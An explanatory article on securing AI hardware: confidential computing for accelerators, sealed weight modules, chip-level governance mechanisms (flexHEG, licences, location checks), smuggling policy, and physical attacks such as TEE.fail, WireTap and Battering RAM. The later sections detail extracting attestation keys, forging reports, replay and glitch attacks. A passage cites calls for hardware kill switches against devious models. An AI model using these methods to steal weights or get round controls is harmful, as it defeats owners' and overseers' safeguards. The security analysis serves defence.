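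*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) included the data in the approval. WADJET is a gate in front of a small accelerator that holds back each job until it has checked the complete list of settings, including the addresses of the input, weights and output. In 11,000 simulated attempts, hostile software combined the first part of one approved job with the rest of another. When the simulated hardware checked each setting separately, 8,000 attempts started an unapproved job, and the other 3,000 happened to match an approved one. When it checked the whole job first, no unapproved job got through. On real hardware, the gate blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated jobs and added about ten microseconds to each start.

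Each WADJET job is a single matrix multiplication, however, and the test model needed 210 jobs for each pass. The gate prevents software from repeating jobs or running them out of order but allows it to skip some, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole model ran. El-Hadedy also describes GuardNN, an earlier design that signs a record of everything that ran. The owner can use this record to detect tampering afterwards, which may be soon enough to discard a sabotaged result but is too late to recover stolen weights.

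The second answer is to give the host fewer programs to rearrange. Engineers can combine many small programs into one *fused* program, which might take an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted token with no stopping point in between. The accelerator would accept only fused programs that somebody has verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. In the example, the attacker could no longer ask for a result after one multiplication. Thiergart and colleagues note that a company could do this without the chipmaker's help, although doing so might make the company's own software more complicated. The company would also have to repeat the verification whenever its engineers changed a program, which could happen daily in a research laboratory.

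### The slowdown and the work since Ascend-CC

Ascend-CC's slowdown depended mainly on how long the model took to answer. With GPT-Neo, a small model of 125 million weights, an answer took 16.03% longer for a prompt of 50 tokens but only 0.91% longer for one of about 2,000. With Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights, the slowdown was generally below 0.1%. Loading the small model took 50% to 71% longer, but a model is loaded only once per session. After that, only prompts and answers need encryption, and they are tiny compared with the weights.

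These figures probably understate the slowdown a little. The tests ran one request at a time on a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the larger models took seconds to respond. On a faster chip, the same fixed delay would be a bigger share of the response time. A more serious limitation is that the tests used a single NPU, while a frontier model needs many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Ascend-CC has no tested way to protect those links. Still, the results are good evidence that distrusting the host need not reduce speed much.

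Related work in 2026 has mostly concerned small devices. WADJET and WarpGuard ran on embedded boards, and FlexServe is for phones. *Tessera* (2026), for accelerators in edge devices, decrypts weights as they stream into the chip, so the memory modules outside hold only ciphertext. Its encryption hides the weights but doesn't detect changes, so an attacker with a device on the memory connection could flip bits and quietly damage the model, which might be enough for a saboteur. The proposed remedy is a tree of check values whose root stays inside the chip.

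Thiergart and colleagues still list it as an open question whether suitable accelerators for data centres will be available in time. Customers can't make the change themselves if a chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, as the SL5 draft requires. A company that wants device-controlled isolation therefore has to persuade a chipmaker to build it in years ahead, while the next chip is still being designed.

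### The secure weight module

Ascend-CC adds restrictions to a general-purpose accelerator. A *secure weight module* would start with a device that can do very little. Nobody has built this sealed device, but the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* describes a design with five main parts:

| Part | What it does | Attack it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once store | Keeps the weights separate from working memory and prevents later changes | Altering the model, for instance to remove its safeguards |
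| Fixed pathways | Let the circuits use the weights without copying them into working memory | Moving weights to a place from which they could leave |
| Inference-only instructions | Run a finished model, with no general commands for copying data | Hostile programs and many composition attacks |
| Independent monitor | Checks continuously that the chip performs only valid operations, and raises a fault if not | Faults or flaws that make the main circuits misbehave |
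| Minimal interface | Takes requests and returns limited answers | Attacks through drivers and operating systems, and bulk copying |

These parts depend on one another. Fixed pathways alone would not stop the attack with the identity matrix, because the weights would leave the chip as the result of a legitimate multiplication. The interface must also accept only ordinary prompts, so that nobody can feed a chosen matrix into an inner layer, and the instructions must run every prompt through the whole model. The agenda also includes protections against subtler attacks, such as fixed time slots for using the chip's internal connections, so that nobody can learn about one part from delays in another.

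The main attraction of a module is that it has less to attack. According to the agenda, even advanced TEEs depend on dozens of components, and a failure in any one of them could expose the weights. A module would contain no operating system or driver. It might also be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that certain failures can't happen, which is probably impractical for a commercial GPU with billions of transistors. RAND also calls for formally verified protocols in its inference-only data centres. Unlike those data centres, a complete module is probably several years away, according to the agenda.

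The obvious model for the device is the hardware security module (HSM), which banks and certificate authorities have long used to protect keys. But an HSM contains fairly simple circuits and protects only short keys, while a secure weight module would have to contain something close to a full GPU, with far more memory, heat and traffic.

There is a deeper difference in what their answers reveal. An HSM can sign a million messages without giving away its key, even if an attacker chooses the messages. Cryptographers design signature schemes for exactly this purpose, and support them with proofs that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be intractable. A model's answers have no such guarantee. Consider a toy model with two weights, which computes

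*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

If a user enters 1 and 0, the answer is *w*₁, and if the user enters 0 and 1, the answer is *w*₂. The user has extracted the whole model with two ordinary questions, even though the hardware worked perfectly. Real models are much larger and less regular, so extraction is much harder, but their answers still carry information about the weights because useful answers depend on the weights.

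The interface can limit how much leaks at a time. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per probability, the full list takes 1.6 million bits, while the chosen token takes about 17. Returning only the token cuts the maximum leak about 94,000-fold. The agenda also suggests hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding carefully measured noise to answers, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

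As with the cap on a Weight Enclave's outgoing data, a low enough limit makes copying the exact weights very slow. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, calculates that a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take over three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second.

### Where the sealed module fits badly

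The leakage limit assumes that the thief wants the exact weights. A thief could instead use distillation, which copies a model through its answers, the one thing the module has to let out. The proposed defences all have drawbacks. Adding noise makes answers worse for honest users too, and someone can avoid detection by spreading questions across many accounts. According to the agenda, preventing distillation is an open problem for many uses and a prerequisite for realising the module's full potential. But distilled copies are usually worse than the original, so a module that left distillation as the only route would still be a considerable improvement on a drive full of weights.

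The design suits training less well, because training changes the weights at every step and a write-once store doesn't allow that. *Interpretability* research, which tries to work out how a model reaches its answers, needs the intermediate values that the module is built to hide. Releasing those values would be dangerous, because someone who sees a single layer's inputs and outputs can often solve for its weights, much as in the toy model. But the research may matter for safety, so a company can't simply give it up to protect its secrets.

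Ascend-CC's milder restrictions cause some of the same problems. Dhar and colleagues expect their approach to work for training, but they tested only inference. Researchers often use PyTorch in a mode that runs each operation as soon as they enter it, and nobody can approve in advance a sequence that the researcher hasn't decided on yet. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether sequence checks and fused programs are feasible for training, for interpretability, and for inference at the scale they expect.

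A company might therefore put finished models in modules and keep training on ordinary accelerators, behind the guards and vestibules that the second view recommends. This would protect the copies that spread to many data centres, often in buildings the company doesn't own. But an attacker would then know to look for the remaining unprotected copies where the company trains its models.

If engineers find a flaw in a module's firmware, they need a safe way to replace it, but the update changes the measurements that attestation relies on. One of the agenda's goals is updates that neither break attestation nor leave a gap during the changeover. Updates can't fix flaws in the circuits themselves, and circuits built for today's transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, might not run the architectures that replace transformers. The update mechanism is also a new target,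 because anyone who controls the signing key might be able to issue firmware that releases the weights.

The agenda suggests aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. Encryption alone seems unlikely to cause a larger loss, given Ascend-CC's results and the average loss of nearly 4% in Nvidia's tests of Blackwell. The agenda expects the design of the accelerator to be the main constraint. This seems right, because a module's makers would have to come within 10% of the performance of commercial chips that improve with every generation, while selling to a much smaller market.

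Specialised hardware can also be faster. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that have one model's weights built permanently into their transistors, a more extreme version of the write-once store. The chips produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. But each chip is tied to a single model, so a company that releases a new model has to manufacture new chips. The weights are also part of the circuit, so the chip couldn't erase them if somebody opened it.

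## The view that secure hardware should also bind its owner

Supporters of the fourth view want secure hardware that can also constrain its owner, by enforcing agreed rules or by proving to outsiders that the owner has kept them. The defences in the first three views all serve the owner. A secure weight module, for example, would keep thieves away from a company's model, but it wouldn't stop the company from using the model however it liked or from shipping accelerators to a country where American law doesn't allow them.

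Some American legislators want hardware that binds its owner because they hope to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Some researchers are more interested in agreements between states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that major powers won't accept serious limits on AI unless they can check that their rivals accept them too, and that thorough inspections would expose secrets. A neutral inspector could protect those secrets by reporting only whether each side had complied, but they think it would be extremely hard to find one that every major power trusts. They propose building this checking into the chips instead.

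The owner is the hardest kind of insider to stop. A corrupt technician gets a few minutes at a rack, possibly on camera, while an owner has years and controls the cameras. The owner can also take the machine to a laboratory and buy spares to destroy while learning how to open it. If the owner is a major state, it also has the resources of an OC5 attacker. The guards and escorts of an SL5 building won't stop the owner, because they work for it. The only remaining protections are the hardware itself and any outside inspections the owner has agreed to.

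### The guarantee processor

The proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, puts an accelerator, its memory and a second chip called the *guarantee processor* inside one sealed enclosure. All traffic between the accelerator and the outside world passes through the guarantee processor, which can read the data and instructions and some of the accelerator's internal state. It can also encrypt and sign outgoing data and block the accelerator from running. Whether anyone can build an enclosure that withstands attack by a state is a separate question.

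Blocking is optional. If states only want verification, each guarantee processor could count the computing its accelerator did for a training run. The processors could combine their counts into one signed statement that the run stayed below an agreed total. A rival state could check the statement without learning the exact count or anything else about the model. With blocking switched on, the processors could stop any run above a certain size that lacked particular safety features.

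*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes putting the guarantee processor directly in the accelerator's data path, an arrangement called an *interlock*. The processor then has direct access to the data and doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's internal workings. One way to build an interlock is to modify the network card, which already carries the accelerator's traffic to other servers. An outside company might be able to do this without the chipmaker's help.

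The guarantee processor accepts a change to its rules only if enough members of an agreed group have signed it. The group might be the owner alone or several states, and an update can change who must approve the next one. To prevent an owner from keeping an old, weaker version forever, the processor could require a new update about every three months and block the accelerator if none is installed.

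Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. Their estimates rule that out for the most secure version, in which the chipmaker builds the guarantee processor into the accelerator. They estimate that changing all the leading designs would take 1 to 4 years and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the chipmakers start. Adding parts to existing accelerators would be faster, but an owner could more easily separate an added part from the chip it is meant to monitor.

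### A limit on how many chips may work together

One possible rule is a maximum cluster size, which would let people use small groups of chips freely but prevent very large training runs. Suppose the limit is 1,000 accelerators. The steps and numbers here are an illustration of how guarantee processors could enforce it:

1. The owner sends each guarantee processor a list of the accelerators that are to work together.
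2. Each processor challenges the others to prove that they are genuine and have the current rules installed.
3. Each processor counts the names and stops if there are more than 1,000.
4. The processors agree on a secret key for the group, and each one records that its accelerator belongs to no other group.
5. From then on, they encrypt all traffic within the group and discard anything that arrives without a valid tag.

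If the owner plugs in a 1,001st accelerator, it can't exchange usable data with the rest. But the owner could set up two groups of 1,000 and pass gradients between them through ordinary computers. The rule therefore also needs a cap on the data that leaves each group, much like the cap on a Weight Enclave. For a model with a trillion weights and 16 bits per gradient, one exchange is 16 trillion bits, which would take nearly two days at 100 Mbit/s. Training normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

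The limit on chips is really a limit on speed. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the group can do

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly eight years. With accelerators ten times as fast, it would take less than ten months, so somebody would have to lower the limit as chips improved. This is a good reason to make the rules updatable, but updatable rules also mean that a buyer today can't know what the chips will be allowed to do in five years.

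### Licences that run out

A simpler mechanism might need only new firmware. The accelerator would work only while it held a valid *licence*, a short file signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the issuer could renew the licence only after auditors had seen evidence that the owner was following the rules.

The licence has to name a particular chip, or one honest customer's licence could run a thousand smuggled chips. It also has to expire even if the owner turns back a clock. For example, the chip could generate a random number before each renewal, accept only a licence containing that number, and then count its own running hours until the licence expires.

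If a licence lasts for 90 days of running time, a smuggled chip can run for at most 90 more days. A seven-day licence would cut that to seven, but a ten-day outage at the licensing office would then stop the chips of every honest customer who ran them continuously.

A licence has one clear advantage over a remote shut-off command, because it still runs out if the owner unplugs the network cable to block commands. David Leppik, a reader, made a similar point in a comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). He wrote that in a Chinese server farm that blocks outside connections, remote management would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely, depending on how the designers had made it fail.

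Firmware licences are weaker against an owner with a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone installs altered firmware and then applies a *voltage glitch*, a brief disturbance of the power supply, exactly when the accelerator checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against glitches, the check can wrongly succeed, and the altered firmware can then ignore the licence. A technician would struggle to do this in a guarded rack, but an owner can try it thousands of times on a bench.

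### Location from signal delay

Export rules depend on where a chip is, and an owner can feed a chip false GPS signals. It is harder to cheat a check based on the speed of light. A server in a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Light covers at most 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds

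distance ≤ 300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. That range includes the data centres of southern Malaysia but no part of mainland China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection.

An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance that the formula gives. Every millisecond spent computing the signature adds 150 km of uncertainty. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by CSET, a research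 centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

The check fails if the owner extracts the chip's signing key. A cheap device beside the landmark could then reply on behalf of a chip thousands of kilometres away.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that these timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, are the most robust and feasible way to verify location. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But CSET also says that their significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a trusted third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that a single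 body track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

### Smuggling, Congress and Nvidia's software

Nobody now seriously disputes that chip smuggling happens. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of it and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he regretfully believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

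The amount of smuggling is much less certain. Nvidia called it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. These claims are compatible if most of that half is remote use. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and some people also suspect it of smuggling. A location check would catch only the smuggling, because a chip rented out for remote use stays at its declared location.

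Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, originally wanted to track chips after sale and stop any chip without a proper export licence from starting up. In his May 2025 talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) also proposed time-limited licences and international cooperation on licensing GPUs.

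The *Chip Security Act*, which Foster and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that month, is milder. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic visits by auditors, and the quoted passage doesn't require a diverted chip to stop working. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that predictable audits give the owner a chance to move the evidence.

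The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

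On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which neither chamber had yet voted on. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A former White House official told them that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's contents.

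A week earlier, on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require *neoclouds* (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI hardware) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers already use the software to monitor more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites and to appoint a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia gave no start date for the software requirement.

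This software should help with careless customers and with companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. But a smuggler can choose not to install it, or can install it and switch the machine off before moving it. Nvidia might notice that the machine had gone silent, but somebody would still have to look for it.

### The case against controls in chips

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts in claiming that Nvidia had mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely. It also mentioned the American proposals for tracking. Days later, Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained *backdoors* (hidden ways in) or *kill switches* (ways to disable them remotely), and argued that no chip should have either.

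Nvidia's main argument was that a control the customer can't remove is a permanent security weakness, which hackers and hostile states will look for too. The company compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and that let officials decrypt users' messages. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could evade the official access and still use the encryption, so the chip put honest users at risk without reliably letting officials read the messages of people who wanted to avoid it.

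The danger is greatest when many chips depend on one key. Suppose a million accelerators shut down on any command signed with the same key. Anyone who steals the key can disable all of them at once, including those that serve hospitals or armies, with about the same effort as disabling one. Without such a kill switch, the attacker would have to break into each data centre separately.

Licences reduce this danger but don't remove it. Someone who steals the licensing key can issue false licences but can't cancel real ones. However, an attacker who keeps the licensing office offline until the licences expire causes the same mass shutdown. Someone who controls the manufacturers' firmware signing keys might be able to do even more damage.

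A guarantee processor also raises concerns about surveillance because it has access to everything that enters and leaves the accelerator, whereas a location check reveals fairly little. A customer might accept a rule about training runs and still worry that a later update would send prompts or business secrets to a foreign government. This worry is harder to dismiss because the processor is flexible, which its designers value.

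Foreign buyers may also decide they can't rely on American chips at all. Beijing denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China, as the target, could be expected to object, but companies in friendlier countries have complaints too. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that extra safeguards were good for weeding out bad actors but that the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region". Even if the controls never fail, lost sales could help Chinese chipmakers, whose products would have no American controls.

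Some supporters of kill switches instead want them to stop misbehaving models. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* describes a speech by Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, who called for real-time kill switches in AI clusters and sensors to detect abnormal behaviour. Ho argued that safety work in software assumes that people can always turn the system off, and he wanted the hardware to ensure that they can. If only the owner can operate the switch, it raises few of Nvidia's objections about foreign control, although a thief might still find a way to use it and a government might later ask for a key.

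### Open designs and shared control

Petrie and colleagues accept much of the case against hidden controls. They propose publishing the entire design so that anyone can look for backdoors, and letting outsiders check that the finished devices match it. The circuit that destroys the keys when someone opens the enclosure would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

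That removes the instant kill switch, but anyone who can withhold the compulsory updates can still shut down the chip, though not instantly.

Sharing control among several parties helps protect against both forged and blocked updates. If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, a thief has to steal *k* keys to forge one, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties have to refuse to sign to block a genuine one. With five states and three required signatures, both numbers are three, so one stolen key or one refusal does no harm. If all five must sign, forgery becomes very hard, but any one state can let everyone's chips lapse by refusing to sign.

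Parties could allow chips to keep running under the old rules when they can't agree on an update, but then a state that prefers the old rules has an incentive to block any update. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules. If the guarantee processor always permitted small clusters, for example, a failed negotiation would stop the largest training runs but not a hospital's computers.

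Proponents answer the surveillance concern by saying that the guarantee processor can encrypt data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and can release signed conclusions without the details behind them. This is a good answer if the code works as claimed. Open code makes that much easier to check, though the customer also has to know that the factory built the published design.

These replies defend flexHEG much better than they defend the American legislation. China has no vote on the defence bill, and Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own service, though its code is open source. But location checks without a shut-off are much less dangerous if somebody steals a key, because the thief might make a chip appear to be in the wrong country but couldn't turn it off. A person could therefore reasonably support tracking and oppose kill switches. Nvidia seems to have moved towards roughly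 this position, although its 2025 defence of tracking features stressed that they were optional, and this one will be mandatory for overseas neoclouds.

### What different owners could get past

Petrie and Aarne distinguish owners who cheat only if they can hide it from owners who would cheat openly. For the first kind, the enclosure only has to be *tamper-evident*, so that an inspector can see afterwards that someone opened it. Owners of the second kind, such as a state that has already decided to leave a treaty, won't care what an inspector finds, so the enclosure has to be *tamper-responsive*, meaning that it immediately erases the keys and perhaps permanently disables the accelerator when someone opens it.

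| Mechanism | Owner it could stop | Owner who could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on the host | A company that fears losing its supplier | Anyone willing to remove or alter it |
| Timed location check | A smuggler who can't extract keys and fears an investigation | A laboratory that extracts keys, or a smuggler who doesn't mind being found out |
| Time-limited licence in firmware | A smuggler or company without hardware experts | A laboratory that defeats the start-up check |
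| Tamper-evident flexHEG | A state that wants to cheat in secret, if inspectors can visit | A state that cheats openly |
| Tamper-responsive flexHEG | A state that would cheat openly, if the enclosure holds | A state that can open the enclosure without setting it off |

Most chips already sold lack these mechanisms and so are unaffected by them. The mechanisms would also matter less for a country that makes its own accelerators, unless it agreed to install them.

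Defenders sometimes have an advantage because an attacker must break many chips. A spy who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one accelerator, but a smuggler with 10,000 licensed chips has to defeat the licence on every one. If each chip takes a skilled worker a day, that is about 40 years of work for one person, or most of a year for a team of 50. A flaw that let the smuggler defeat the licence through software would remove this advantage, because repeating the attack would take almost no work.

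A limit on cluster size is more fragile. In the illustration above, every accelerator in a group normally receives the group's combined gradients, so an owner who takes over one guarantee processor can send those gradients to another group, ignoring the cap. An exchange that would have taken nearly two days under the cap takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. To join 100,000 accelerators, the owner would need to break only about 100 enclosures, one for each group of 1,000.

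## How much physical access achieves against present chips

Nobody yet sells a sealed accelerator, so researchers have tested physical attacks on ordinary servers and GPUs. Their results matter most for the first view, which has chips encrypt data and relies on guards to prevent physical attacks. That view is easier to defend if such attacks require a well-funded laboratory, as they seemed to for a while. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory modules. The data was encrypted, but they could see which addresses the processor was reading, and from these they deduced confidential data from two programs. The equipment for such work costs around $170,000, according to published estimates.

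In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the encrypted memory of recent Intel and AMD servers. They bought parts second-hand and assembled them with tweezers and simple soldering irons. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), their own summary of the attack, puts its cost at under $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker, the amateur, who has up to $1,000.

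### Encryption that repeats itself

A processor in confidential mode encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules beside it. *TEE Anchor*, a 2026 paper on defending against such attacks, blames the recent ones largely on how server processors do this. The ciphertext depends on only three things:

*C* = Enc(*K*, *a*, *v*)

where *K* is the key, *a* the address in memory and *v* the value stored there. While the key stays the same, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this *deterministic* encryption.

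Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at address 50, and somebody is watching the wires:

| Write | Value at address 50 | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|
| First | No | 7F |
| Second | Yes | C2 |
| Third | No | 7F |
| Fourth | Yes | C2 |

If the observer knows what the program stored in the first two writes, they can build a dictionary, 7F for "no" and C2 for "yes", and read every later answer without learning the key. The dictionary works only for address 50, because "yes" would encrypt to a different value at address 51.

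This method is better suited to finding small secrets than to copying large files. The cipher encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, each with 2¹²⁸ possible values, so nobody could compile a dictionary of all possible blocks of model weights. An attacker would instead look for a value with few possibilities, such as one step in a calculation with a secret key, to recover the key and then use it.

Encryption of this kind also doesn't detect changes to the data. If an attacker overwrites a ciphertext, the processor decrypts the new one, usually to random numbers, and may continue running. A more effective attack is *replaying* an old ciphertext. Suppose address 50 records whether a user has administrator's rights, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". An attacker who puts C2 back restores the old rights, because C2 still decrypts to "yes".

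A processor can prevent both problems by adding a check value to each block and including in the encryption a counter *n* that rises with every write, so that *C* = Enc(*K*, *a*, *n*, *v*). The same value then encrypts differently each time, and an old ciphertext doesn't match the current count. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied its encryption on every write, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) credits this with resisting the new attacks. But counters and check values take up space and need protection themselves. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to the weaker scheme on servers to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

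### How TEE.fail obtained the key

TEE.fail attacked all the main forms of protection on current Intel and AMD servers. Intel's SGX protects a small part of a program, called an *enclave*. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's confidential computing normally relies on either TDX or SEV-SNP on the host.

The attackers put an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and connected it to a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. This setup could observe only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they also altered the core of the host's operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel and make the processor keep fetching it from memory. Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even if the host's operating system is hostile, so altering it was a fair test, but the attacker needs control of the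 host's software as well as access to its memory slots. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account in which the attack takes about three minutes.

On Intel machines they wanted the key with which a small Intel-signed program vouches for the processor. Each time the program signs something, it picks a new secret number *k*. In the usual scheme, it then publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

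*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) ÷ *k*

Here *z* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the permanent signing key, and the arithmetic wraps round like a clock's. Everybody may know *r*, *s* and *z*. But anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the equation to find the permanent key:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) ÷ *r*

The program works through *k* a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a small table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries. The observer records what each entry looks like when encrypted, sees which one the program uses, and so learns four bits of *k*. If *k* is 256 bits long, 64 such observations reveal all of it. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

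The server had all of Intel's security updates, and Intel's checking system rated it fully trustworthy. With the key, the attackers could sign false reports that any software they chose, on any processor, was running under Intel's protection.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted only the signing keys of a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that stops hostile host software from reading encrypted data in memory, but it can't stop someone from reading that data off the wires to memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on the older EPYC Milan processor that extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

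### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

Before a key service releases the key to a model's weights, it normally checks two signed reports, one about the protected virtual machine and one about the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the first with the stolen Intel key. For the second, they used a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer. A programming-notebook application and a language-model chat application then passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check while running without hardware protection.

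The GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU in the right mode answered the challenge. The protected virtual machine has to check that this is the GPU it will use. A fake virtual machine can skip that check, forward the challenge to any GPU that will respond, and send back the answer.

The attack therefore forged the proof of protection. It did not read a GPU's memory, extract an Nvidia signing key or break the encryption between host and GPU, and the researchers did not steal a commercial model's weights. But a forged report may be enough to steal a model. If the owner's key service accepts the report, it will send the key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker can decrypt the weights without touching the GPU meant to run them.

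The attacker could do the physical tampering outside the data centre, without having to get an interposer past a guard. Somebody could buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract its key at home, and use that key to impersonate a protected machine. A corrupt administrator at the cloud company could then direct the model owner's encrypted files to the impostor.

A company can easily block this route by keeping a list of the processors it uses and refusing to release keys to any others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a known, secure data centre. The attacker must then extract a key from a listed processor, which a technician with access to the rack might try to do. Fitting the interposer would normally mean switching the server off, and the technician would struggle to explain the logic analyser to an escort. But if a server leaves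 the room for repair, someone could have an afternoon to extract the key before the server returns with the same processor, still on the list.

Protecting Intel's attestation key alone would not be enough either. Secret Network, a blockchain system for confidential transactions, kept the same master key in the enclave of every participating machine. The researchers obtained that master key without Intel's key, by using the interposer to take a private key directly from one machine's enclave.

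### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks became public a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, by the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, was an earlier version for older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, took a different approach.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
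| Cost | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Use of the interposer | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
| Main result | An Intel attestation key and forged reports | Reading and writing SGX memory; corrupting or replaying SEV-SNP memory | An Intel attestation key and forged reports; application keys on Intel and AMD |
| GPU memory read? | No | No | No |

WireTap took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. The WireTap team used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network, which then sent them its master secret. They advised such networks to restrict who can join as a trusted machine.

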